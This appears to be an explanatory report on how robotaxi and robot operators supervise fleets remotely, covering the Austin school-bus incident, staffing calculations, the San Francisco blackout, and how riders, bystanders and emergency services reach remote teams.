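Fixed thresholds don't account for whether a person is likely to help. Researchers have therefore tried learned deferral, in which software learns from past cases when to pass a decision to a person. Jiang and colleagues built such a system for robots that explore tunnels and other rough ground. When a robot gets stuck, a person marks a point on the map for it to head towards.

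The system was trained on records of 134 simulated explorations. It gained a point whenever the robot covered new ground and lost one whenever the robot didn't. If an alert led to help and the robot then made progress, the system gained between 6 and 11 points, depending on how much ground the robot covered. If the help achieved nothing, the system lost a point. It also lost a point if nobody responded to an alert and the robot got going by itself, because the alert had been unnecessary.

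During training, the system also learned to predict how well the robot would do alone and how much a person's help would achieve. These predictions roughly correspond to the two error rates in the rule for asking for help. Once trained, the system sent most of its alerts when it predicted that the robot would do badly alone, and it sent more when it also predicted that help would work.

A robot sometimes frees itself just after an alert, and the person who responded then gets the credit. To check whether help made a difference, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations in simulation, once with a person's help and once without. The robot covered 7.7 square metres more on average with help.

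The outdoor experiment compared the learned alerts with the fixed thresholds. Each of the 20 participants supervised the robot for ten minutes under each method.

| Average per session | Fixed thresholds | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts followed by help and progress | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Workload, out of 100 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

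The learned system interrupted people less often, and each interruption achieved more. Recovery after an alert took 11 seconds instead of 14, but this difference could be due to chance. People did not trust the robot more or rate the alerts as more useful. Jiang and colleagues suggest that fixed thresholds are easy to understand because they trigger alerts when the robot has visibly stopped.

The participants were mostly novices, and each supervised a single robot on a single kind of task. The success rate also covers only the alerts the system sent, so it doesn't show how often the robot needed help but sent no alert. For machines in public places, the choice of reward is a bigger problem. This system was rewarded for covering ground, which is reasonable in an empty tunnel. On a sidewalk, the same reward would teach a robot nothing about a person waiting for it to clear a ramp. An operator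 could add a penalty for blocking people, but would first need a way to detect them and would have to decide how much their time and safety are worth.

### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin requested help at a sensible moment and received a wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) draws on video evidence to describe the incident. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The street has two lanes in each direction with no divider, and Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus like this. It was daylight and clear.

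The Waymo car, coming the other way with nobody inside, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its remote staff a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before anyone answered, another car overtook on the Waymo's side of the road. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and there was no crash.

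The NTSB's account is preliminary and gives no probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes too far. The agent's answer was wrong, but investigators had not yet explained why the agent gave it or why one wrong answer was enough to send the car past the bus. The same article reports that Waymo was cooperating and running tests with the district's buses to better understand their lighting patterns. The incident was one of a series reported in Austin. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the federal regulator began examining in November 2026 whether an earlier recall had fixed the problem.

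The NTSB doesn't describe what the agent saw. Flashing lights are dark for part of each cycle, so a still image or jerky video could have made them appear to be off. Or the agent may have been careless, or seen other cars passing and assumed passing was allowed. The question also combined two things, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so the answer "No" doesn't show which one the agent got wrong.

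Markey's office asked whether a slow connection was to blame and whether the agent held a US driver's licence. The agent was in Michigan, so this case isn't evidence of a problem with Waymo's overseas staffing. A slow connection is also an unlikely explanation, because the bus was standing still with its stop arms out.

### Can a car reject bad advice?

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. His office replied that the Austin incident casts doubt on that assurance. The companies' examples help explain how both sides could be partly right. Waymo and Motional describe cars that do not proceed because something is in the way. Zoox says its robotaxi would ignore guidance that "conflicts with reality".

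When something is in the way, the software has its own evidence that the advice is wrong. The car in Austin had no such evidence against the information its agent gave it. Its path past the bus was presumably clear, since it got through without hitting anything, so a check for obstacles would have found no reason to stop. The danger was that a child might step out, which is why the law requires drivers to wait even when the road looks empty.

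The car had also asked because its software was unsure, which makes the software a weak check on the answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agents answer this question wrongly 0.5 percent of the time. If the software estimates a 50 percent chance that the signals are active, a "No" should lower that estimate to 0.5 percent, so the car would have little reason to reject it. If the software had been 98 percent sure that the signals were active, the same "No" would leave about a 20 percent chance that they were. That is far too high to drive past a school bus, so the car should reject the answer. The software can therefore catch a person's mistake when its own estimate was already close to certain, but it is least able to do so when it is unsure and most needs help.

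Waymo's letter is worded more cautiously than the senator's summary of it. Waymo wrote that its software refuses unsafe path suggestions and can reject advice "if it deems it appropriate". This leaves the judgement to the software, so the Austin incident doesn't strictly contradict the letter. But the incident does show that the assurance is much weaker for factual questions than for suggested paths. Markey had also asked for details of every crash, disengagement or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. In its reply, five weeks after the Austin incident, Waymo declined to provide them, calling the information confidential.

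Waymo could make the car less likely to act on a wrong answer without requiring agents to be perfect. A mistaken "No" sent the car past children getting on the bus, whereas a mistaken "Yes" would only have kept an empty car waiting until the bus left. The car could therefore accept a "Yes" at once but need more evidence before acting on a "No", such as a second agent's agreement or a clear view of the stop arms folded against the bus. It could also send agents separate questions about whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its stop arms are out. Each of these changes would give agents more questions to answer and make cars wait longer. A second agent would probably catch a slip by the first, but not an error caused by a shared picture in which the lights happened to look dark.

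## How many supervisors does a fleet need, and what happens when too many machines ask at once?

When a car sends a request for help, a person must be free to answer it. Operators can plan for this as call centres do, by treating the requests as a queue. Waiting time depends on how often requests arrive, how long each takes to handle and how many agents are on duty.

The average number of busy agents is the rate at which requests arrive multiplied by the time each takes to handle. In February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 vehicles and 70 agents. If we assume that each vehicle in a fleet of that size asks for help once every two hours and that each request takes a minute, the fleet sends 25 requests a minute and keeps 25 agents busy on average.

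Twenty-five agents would not be enough, because requests sometimes bunch together by chance. Call centres allow for this with the Erlang C formula, which Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies to remote operators. For N agents and an average of A busy ones, the chance that a request has to wait is

P(wait) = T / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(N−1)/(N−1)! + T), where T = (A^N / N!) × N / (N − A)

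With A at 25, the formula gives these results:

| Agents on duty | Share of requests that wait |
|---|---|
| 30 | 25% |
| 35 | 4% |
| 40 | 0.4% |

With 70 agents, practically no request would wait. On an ordinary day the team would look overstaffed.

Robotics researchers describe the same balance as "fan-out", the number of machines one person can serve. It equals the average time between one machine's requests divided by the time a person needs to handle each request, including the time to understand the scene. In *FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising inspection drones, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and replanning a route took about 51 seconds. If every request took that long, one person could serve about five drones, compared with 120 cars in the imaginary fleet.

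### When one city asks at once

Suppose something goes wrong in a city where 1,000 of the cars are driving, and each of them requests help every 15 minutes of driving. Each request takes an agent 1.5 minutes to answer. The other 2,000 cars request help as often as before and occupy 17 agents. The remaining 53 agents can answer about 35 requests a minute.

If nobody had to wait, the 1,000 cars would send about 61 requests a minute. The agents can't keep up with that, so a line forms. Cars waiting in line don't run into new problems, so the line grows only until requests fall to 35 a minute. At that point, about 530 cars are driving, 53 are getting help and 417 are waiting, each for about 12 minutes.

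Those 53 agents can support only about 583 cars. Each additional car adds one car to the line of those waiting and adds no driving, so the operator could take 417 cars off the road and the rest would cover the same distance. More than 200 cars would be waiting after the first 15 minutes, before the operator could call in many extra people.

This calculation assumes that 17 agents are reserved for the other cities. If all requests joined a single line instead, cars would wait about 11 minutes, even in cities where nothing had gone wrong.

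A daily average would hide all of this. If the trouble lasted four hours, the requests would average out to work for about 39 agents across the whole day, just over half of the 70. An operator who put that average into Erlang C would get no warning either, because the formula assumes that requests arrive independently, while cars caught in the same blackout, flood or network failure ask for help at the same time.

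*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) estimates the staff needed for driverless taxis when requests come in batches of 100, 250 or 500. It uses New York taxi data and the robotaxi company Cruise's records of its software disengaging. If the imaginary fleet still sent an average of 25 one-minute requests a minute, but in a batch of 500 every 20 minutes, 70 agents would need more than seven minutes to clear each batch. The average request would wait about three minutes, compared with almost no wait if requests arrived independently.

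### Estimates of the ratio

Goodall estimated that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle drove itself. That is roughly one operator for every 600 vehicles on the road at a given moment. He assumed that a vehicle needs help once every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's software disengaged in California in 2018, and that each case takes five minutes.

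He then imagined an emergency in which every vehicle in Boston needed a remote driver at once. That would take 147,000 people, nearly eight times the staff for the whole country. A real failure would rarely stop every car in a city, but the example shows that the national average is a poor guide to the staff needed in a local emergency.

The 397-hour figure is probably far too optimistic for remote assistance because it is based on disengagements, and cars may request advice much more often. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) cites a press report that Cruise's cars triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles in San Francisco. At an assumed 12 mph, that is every 12 to 25 minutes, about a thousand times as often as in Goodall's estimate.

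Hickert and colleagues studied the narrower job of watching automated cars merge on motorways. They reconstructed the traffic of Wednesday 1 August 2018 at 1,097 merge points in three Californian counties. A merge needed a supervisor only if the car and another vehicle could both reach the merge point within five seconds. In Los Angeles County, with a quarter of vehicles automated, the busiest moment required 32 supervisors. Giving every automated car its own supervisor for its whole time on the motorway would have required 5,067.

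In that case, the peak of 32 busy supervisors was about four times the average of 8.1. A peak that high would have been almost impossible if merges had arrived independently at a constant rate, but traffic varies through the day, and Los Angeles had a sharp afternoon spike. This was a normal weekday, with no storm or blackout.

To plan for longer periods, Hickert and colleagues used a formula from an earlier paper, *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021). It gives the share of cars that merge unsupervised because no supervisor is free and a car on a slip road can't wait for one. A single team for all three counties needed fewer people than three separate teams, and the difference grew as the required reliability rose. Pooling helps because demand rarely peaks in separate places at the same time, so an earthquake across all three counties would remove much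 of the advantage.

Remote driving takes far more people, since a driver can steer only one vehicle at a time. In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), one remote driver for every two trucks kept the average wait below 20 minutes. Such waits are acceptable for trucks between trips, but not for a car blocking a junction.

Waymo's published totals imply about 43 vehicles for each agent on duty, and one Baemin worker in Seoul can supervise more than 20 delivery robots. These ratios alone don't show whether a fleet has enough supervisors to be safe. A supervisor with 20 robots that often need help may be busier than one with 100 that rarely do, and either may be overwhelmed if all the machines stop at once.

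### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go.

Waymo's cars handled the blackout at first. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a March 2026 city hearing that requests overloaded the system as the outage continued into the evening. Responses slowed, and some cars remained stopped at intersections. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals during the blackout, but that "a concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog.

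Waymo's cars also stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Some must have stopped more than once, because Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Some accounts mistake the number of stops for a number of vehicles. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. If the totals for long stops and signal crossings cover the same hours and area, the cars made one long stop for every four or five dark signals they crossed.

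Someone had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times. SFCTA reports that first responders dealt directly with at least two of these removals. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, testified that city crews had to move many of the stalled cars. By either account, the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) overstates the recovery by saying that the vehicles "ultimately completed their trips and returned to their depot".

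SFCTA reports that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

The city's dispatchers called Waymo's first responder hotline 31 times that evening, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. So few calls probably didn't cause the delay themselves. Waymo also blamed the slow hotline answers on the surge in assistance requests, which suggests that the same people handled both. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive directly and got through almost at once. California has since required companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

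Waymo paused its service that evening. It told the cars to pull over and park, brought them back to its depots in waves, and resumed service on Sunday afternoon.

### Was it a failure of management?

In Fortune, Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. He thought Waymo lacked the capacity to help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began having trouble. A few days later, in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argued that regulators should demand proof that the company could handle an earthquake.

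Waymo's own account largely supports him on capacity. The company knew its cars might request confirmation at dark traffic signals, and it acknowledged it had designed those checks for an earlier, smaller deployment. With a larger fleet, the same cautious rule took much more staff time.

Waymo had a partial defence for not immediately cancelling trips and pausing service. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, told the hearing that its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. PG&E's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic. But the need to finish trips already under way doesn't explain why Waymo kept accepting new ones.

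Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, offered other possible explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written soon after the blackout. The cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received. Or Waymo might have answered requests in an order that made the jams worse. He noticed in photographs that some robotaxis were blocking others, so helping one car might achieve nothing until someone had moved the car in front of it. Waymo's explanation makes a complete loss of connection unlikely, but answering requests in a poor order could still have made the staff shortage worse.

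Outsiders can't separate the two because Waymo has released so little information. In January, it withheld the number of stalled cars and a timeline of the blackout, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The Voice of San Francisco cites a report that a judge reprimanded Waymo for refusing to disclose the stoppages, which the company called a trade secret. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, how many vehicles the company had per remote operator, or when it would have more capacity.

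The public figure of 43 vehicles per agent is a worldwide average, so it doesn't show how many agents could answer questions from San Francisco that Saturday evening.

### Other stoppages in 2026

The largest known stoppage since then happened in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Cars from Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, began stopping on the city's roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026). The Express Tribune (2026) reports that a traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, out of a local fleet of over 1,000. Other drivers ran into the back of some of the stopped cars, but the police reported no injuries.

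The police suspected a system failure. According to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost contact with the company's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal risk response and made them stop where they were. By the time FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) appeared in September, service had resumed in some outlying districts, but Baidu had still not published the cause.

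If the cars had lost their connection, more remote agents would not have helped, because none could have connected to a car. There were too few people who could get to the cars in person. One rider saw a message on his screen saying that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the SOS button, and an employee answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and let him get out. Another rider spent nearly two hours on an elevated road until the traffic police came.

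On 4 July 2026, crowds and traffic after San Francisco's fireworks trapped dozens of Waymo cars. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 got stuck in the show's only parking area and blocked it for hours. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that some ran out of battery while idling and had to be towed. Remote agents cannot recharge a car, so these cars had to wait for tow trucks.

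KQED also quotes Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, who had seen Waymo cars travel in a long line. If the first "doesn't know what to do", he said, the rest "turn into paperweights". An operator that treats each car as a separate request may send several people to look at the same blockage.

### What several vehicles at once do to a supervisor

Queueing formulas usually assume that an agent works equally well under light and heavy demand. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, came close to testing this by asking 23 people to guide simulated cars through roadworks, with one to four cars requesting help at the same time. Participants had two minutes to deal with all of them.

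On a 20-point scale, average workload rose from 5.5 with one request to 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. People also missed more requests and left cars standing longer. The cars strayed further from the middle of the lane with two requests than with one, but the average per car was no worse with four than with three.

The way people gave advice also mattered. Participants could draw a path with the mouse, place points for the car to follow, or pick one of several paths that the software suggested. Picking a path produced the lowest workload and the shortest neglect, and it needed the fewest inputs, as few as three for each car, compared with seven for placing points and ten for drawing. In a fleet, this kind of interface shortens handling time, so the same number of supervisors can handle more requests.

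The participants were young, had no experience of the job and worked over a connection with no delay. Professionals would probably do better, though real roads could be harder. In San Francisco, an agent's workload may also have depended more on how many cars appeared on the agent's screen than on how many were waiting. A company can give agents one request at a time, which helps them concentrate but leaves the other cars waiting.

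Better displays can help people who have to watch several machines. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) tested people monitoring automated ground and aerial vehicles for hazards. Tactile cues, alone or combined with visual ones, improved their situational awareness more than visual cues alone, without raising their workload. The awareness scores came from a rating questionnaire, so they don't directly measure how quickly someone would rescue a stuck car.

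Too little work is also a problem. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how automation turns people into passive supervisors of systems that rarely fail, who may then struggle to understand what has gone wrong and choose the right response. This matters for any operator that keeps spare staff. In the imaginary fleet, the 70 agents are busy for little more than a third of an ordinary shift, but all of them need to be alert when a blackout starts.

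Air traffic control has dealt with lapses of attention for much longer, and *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* reviews attempts to model and predict them. Most of the studies took place in simulators, and none produced a predictive model validated on live operations. A robotaxi company that claims its software can detect when an agent is losing focus would need to show its own evidence.

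### More staff, fewer questions, triage or an early pause

The table roughly compares the remedies using the imaginary fleet. Each row changes one thing about the 1,000 cars in trouble or the people helping them.

| Change | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 417 | 12 minutes |
| 20 more agents | 197 | 4 minutes |
| Answers take 1 minute instead of 1.5 | 152 | 3 minutes |
| Cars ask after every 30 minutes of driving, not 15 | Very few | Seconds |
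| 500 cars leave the road | Very few | Seconds |

Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to hire more people and to be able to "flex to a much larger workforce in emergencies". The fleet in the example would need about 38 more agents to keep up, an increase of more than half, and would hardly use them on other days. Agents on call would cost less, but they would have to arrive fast and already be qualified to answer the questions. Waymo has also discussed using workers from companies such as the delivery service DoorDash to help stalled cars. That might shorten the wait for someone to reach a car, but it wouldn't speed up remote answers.

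Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests its cars send. It began giving them information about regional power outages so that they could cross intersections with dark signals more decisively. In the example, halving the requests helps more than adding 20 agents. But sending fewer requests is safe only if the cars handle dark signals about as well as the agents did, and Waymo has not published how often agents told a car to wait. The outage information would also have done little for the cars stuck after the fireworks.

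Triage means answering the most urgent requests first, and Waymo told the hearing that it had created a triage system. Triage does not shorten the line, but it can greatly change who waits. In the example, one of the 53 agents becomes free about every two seconds, so a car blocking an ambulance could get help almost immediately. If a tenth of requests had this priority, the others would wait about 13 minutes instead of 12.

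When many cars request help at once, the hard part is identifying the one blocking an ambulance. *FleetAgent* (2026) proposes using short data messages from vehicles to identify those likely to need an operator and to explain their situation quickly. But a car may not detect a fire engine stuck three vehicles behind it, so the system would also need the information that the city's dispatchers were trying to give Waymo by phone.

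Pausing service early reduces how many requests machines make. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) tested a similar idea in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, which simulated delivery robots in a German hospital by replaying records from 33,079 transport requests. The robots needed people to load them, receive the goods and sometimes clean them. A dispatch rule designed to reduce late deliveries started 46 percent of robot trips when no transport worker was idle, compared with 18 percent when trips were assigned to robots at random.

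Siwek and Świetlicka then added a rule that sent out a robot only if idle workers could help it. Calls to staff fell by half and deliveries were slightly less late, mostly because the hospital used its robots less. Delays were still shortest when people carried everything. The simulation covers one hospital and uses assumed task times, but a robotaxi operator could similarly refuse new trips into an area when few agents are free.

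A hospital that pauses robot deliveries can have people carry the packages instead. A robotaxi company that stops taking bookings still has cars on the road, and some of them may need help to park. Riders also lose a way home, possibly when the trains have stopped too. These problems are a reason to reduce service in steps, starting with new trips into the affected area.

Waymo did something like this on 18 November 2026, when heavy rain flooded streets around San Francisco. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, the company tracked the storm, cut the number of cars on the road beforehand and paused service at about 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down elsewhere. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports traffic jams around several cars. The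 disruption appears to have been much smaller than in December, but a flood closes particular streets, while a blackout can darken hundreds of signals at once. The storm was also forecast, unlike the substation fire.

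## How can people on the spot reach the team?

Having enough agents helps only if the people around a machine can reach them. At Waymo, that depends largely on whether those people are customers. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to the California commission that regulates its passenger service, describes how people can contact its agents.

| Who | How they reach Waymo | Response time, by Waymo's account |
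|---|---|---|
| Rider | A button on the car's screen, or phone, chat or email through the app | Calls and chats typically within 60 seconds, emails within 24 hours |
| Bystander | A form on Waymo's website | Within 24 hours |
| First responder | A hotline, which a QR code on the car's window also opens, or the car's speakers | No figure |

Someone standing in front of a Waymo car may therefore wait a day for an answer that a passenger would get in a minute.

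### Riders

Anyone in the car can press the button and talk to an agent, even if a friend booked the trip. The agent sees live information about the trip, can order a replacement car if the trip can't continue, and can call 911. Riders can also dial 911 from the app. Agents sometimes speak first, for example when a rider hasn't buckled a seat belt. Zoox puts an emergency call button above its passengers as well as on the screen and in the app, according to TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*.

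These channels work well for a rider who knows what is wrong and can explain it. One Los Angeles passenger realised she had stepped in dog mess just before boarding. She pressed the button, and the agent thanked her and said the car would return to its depot after her trip.

A rider in serious trouble may be unable to press anything, so the team also has to notice problems itself. In December 2025 a woman gave birth in a Waymo car on her way to a San Francisco hospital. Waymo told Fortune (2025) that its support team had detected "unusual activity", called to check on her and alerted 911. The company declined to explain how the car detected that something was wrong.

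### Sleeping riders

Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo car in Los Angeles on his way home. A remote worker tried repeatedly to wake him through the speakers, then called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended.

TTNews reports that staff speak to the rider and check the interior cameras, and that company rules often require them to call 911 if the rider doesn't respond. A remote worker can't shake the rider's shoulder, as a taxi driver could. In Austin, dispatchers treat the case as a possible heart attack if the remote worker can't tell whether the rider is breathing.

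Austin recorded 99 of these "sleeper" calls in Waymo's first nine months there. Roger Patterson, a commander in the local emergency medical service, said that only about 3 percent required a trip to hospital. Austin officials also said that San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025. Digital Trends' *Robotaxis have a passenger problem that no one thought of* describes a letter San Francisco agencies sent before Waymo's expansion, complaining that Cruise staff had called 911 three times within a couple of months for riders who turned out to be asleep.

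If 3 percent of 911 calls turn out to be real cases, calling makes sense when the harm prevented in each real case is more than about 33 times the cost of a call-out. That is probably true for a heart attack, even allowing for the chance that the crew is needed elsewhere. But not everyone who goes to hospital was in danger of dying. The company also has little reason to look for a cheaper method while the city pays. Bryant Walker Smith told TTNews that local governments are "massively subsidizing" automated driving.

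If Kasendar had been seriously ill, however, help would have come far too late. TTNews doesn't report when the worker first spoke to him or when the 911 call went out, and Waymo's plan sets no time limit for either. A longer wait lets more sleepers wake up by themselves but delays help for a sick rider.

If the camera clearly shows a rider breathing normally, the operator could keep trying to wake the rider and send one of its own employees. If the picture is unclear, the operator should call 911 at once. This would spare ambulance crews some wasted trips, though the operator would need staff nearby late at night and a camera good enough to show someone's chest moving.

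### Bystanders

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was leaving an elementary school in Santa Monica after dropping off a passenger. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a line of traffic and hurried across the road from between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo car, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her. She fell, then got up and walked to the curb. She did not need an ambulance to take her to hospital, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

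The remote agent could call 911 and later move the car without hearing from anyone on the street, because Waymo's software alerts staff to a possible collision. It also alerts them if someone tampers with a car's sensors. Neither alert would have helped Ackerman, whom the Starship robot never touched.

The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't include the time of the 911 call or whether the agent spoke to the girl or any adults nearby. Under Waymo's plan, staff should ask riders about injuries after a crash, but this car had no riders. The agent would have had to judge the girl's condition from the cameras or ask someone in the street.

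Staff can play recorded messages through the car's outside speakers. One is "I'm planning to move but need more space", and another warns people to stop because the authorities are coming. These messages are useful for clearing a path, but they don't let a parent tell staff that a child is hurt or that the car is about to roll over a dropped phone. Under the plan, people outside the car have no quicker way to start a conversation than the web form.

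The phone number on Serve's delivery robots is better in this respect because someone standing next to the robot can call it immediately. But a blind person has to find the robot and touch it to read the braille, and the robot may drive away first.

### Asking passers-by for help

*Peek into the 'White-Box'* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that instead asked people nearby for help. The researchers built it to look like a delivery robot and tested it on a university campus in Sydney. In a staged problem, it stopped at a puddle full of leaves, as if unsure whether it could continue. A pair of lenses on its body flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look saw the robot's view of the puddle and a request for help. Two researchers secretly controlled the robot and its replies.

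Over 15.5 hours at three sites, people stepped in 29 times. In 23 cases they told the robot what to do, usually that it was safe to go on. In four they cleared the path, and in two they pushed the robot. Many enjoyed it, and groups laughed and cheered when the robot moved.

But very few people helped. The researchers' estimates of foot traffic imply that about 13,000 people walked past, with one intervention for about every 450 people. On the busiest path, it was closer to one for every 930. Adding a waving flag and then a beep got more people to look but didn't clearly get more of them to help.

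Interviews with 21 people who noticed the robot but left suggest why they didn't help. Nine hadn't realised that it needed anything, and three were in a hurry. The other nine understood that it was in difficulty but didn't intervene, five because they thought of it as someone else's property and three because they felt unqualified. Those reasons are sensible, since a passer-by who gives a commercial robot bad advice or breaks it can't be sure who will have to pay.

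The puddle was harmless, so "keep going" was always correct. The experiment therefore can't show how good bystanders' advice would be at a real hazard, or what would happen if someone lied to the robot for fun. Because so few people stopped, an operator could treat help from passers-by as a bonus but would still need its own staff.

### Workers who did not want the robot

People with a question about a robot in a building may well ask whoever works there. Those workers may not be on the supervision team, and may not have wanted the robot. *Into the Wild* (Ashkenazi, Skantze and colleagues, 2025) describes two attempts to introduce a multilingual talking robot in Scotland, one at a university's student services centre and the other at a charity's drop-in service for refugees and asylum seekers.

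At the student centre, the researchers sat with support officers to learn what students ask. Then the management changed twice, and the new managers cancelled the project shortly before it was due to start in January 2024. It took months to revive. The researchers showed the staff videos of the robot and every dialogue it could hold, and promised that they needed only a table. The robot was installed just before the next academic year.

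The charity's staff refused to have the robot in the room where they helped visitors. They had never seen it work and couldn't picture how it would fit in. After a demonstration they became more positive, but still preferred to put it in the lounge, where people could ignore it. They also changed its job. A manager suggested helping people enrol in English courses, but staff were reluctant to open their database and the colleges didn't cooperate. The robot's eventual task was to explain a free bicycle rental scheme to people who struggled with the English instructions.

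This account comes from people who wanted the two projects to succeed, so it can't establish that demonstrations generally win staff over. One of the researchers had also volunteered at the charity for two years, which few companies could match. Still, the staff's objections improved the plan, because the staff knew which task visitors needed help with and where a robot would be in the way.

Much of this knowledge never gets written down. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 topics to consider before, during and after a deployment. The researchers drew the list from their own experience and revised it after interviewing six other researchers. The topics cover the robot, the site and the people who run the site. Problems they describe include robots that stop abruptly and make passers-by jump out of the way. Nobody has yet measured whether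 teams that use the checklist have fewer problems.

### Police officers and firefighters

An officer can call Waymo's hotline or talk to the Event Response Team through the car's speakers. An agent can then authorise the officer to switch the car to manual mode and drive it. Waymo says it has trained more than 11,500 first responders in California.

The procedure can be quick when everyone knows it. After the 2026 shooting in Austin, an officer "followed established protocol" to move a robotaxi blocking an ambulance, a spokeswoman for the emergency medical service says in Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). She said the interference was brief and had no significant effect on patient care.

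Senior officials were less satisfied with the general trend. WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* draws on a recording of a private meeting in which officials from San Francisco and Austin told federal regulators that the cars' performance was deteriorating. Mary Ellen Carroll described "backsliding" on problems that had improved. She was discussing many incidents and the spokeswoman only one, so both may be right.

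The hotline fails when nobody answers, as in the San Francisco blackout. Procedures also differ between companies. Tom Dwiggins, fire chief in Chandler, Arizona, told TTNews that crews on a four-minute response can't stop to look up which company's vehicle it is and how to open it. He wants one standard procedure for immobilising a vehicle, opening its doors and reaching its remote staff. A common procedure would probably help more than extra training on each company's system, because firefighters may meet robotaxis too rarely to remember the details.

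The team also asks the emergency services for help. The Verge's *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters* quotes a 911 call in California, obtained by TechCrunch, from one of Waymo's remote workers. The highway patrol had turned traffic around, but the worker explained that "our car is not able to turn around" and asked for officers to drive it away. Waymo has its own roadside crew for this. Officers already there can do it sooner, but they have other work to do at a closed road.

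### When an officer signals to the car

An officer directing traffic normally signals to drivers by hand and has no reason to phone anyone. In November 2026 Waymo filed two recalls, one for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and the other for how cars behaved at intersections where a person directs traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers counts 4,488 vehicles, Waymo's whole fleet, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871. The remedy is a software update, and according to that report Waymo had already installed the one for hand signals.

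It makes sense that staying stopped would be harder than stopping. When an officer raises a hand to one line of cars, then turns to wave another line through, human drivers in the first line remember to wait. A car that acts only on what its cameras currently show could treat the lowered hand as permission to go. Waymo hasn't said that this is what happened. Hogan raises a similar difficulty in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, where he asks what a car should do if it loses sight of the person directing traffic. He also asks what it should do if that person isn't a police officer.

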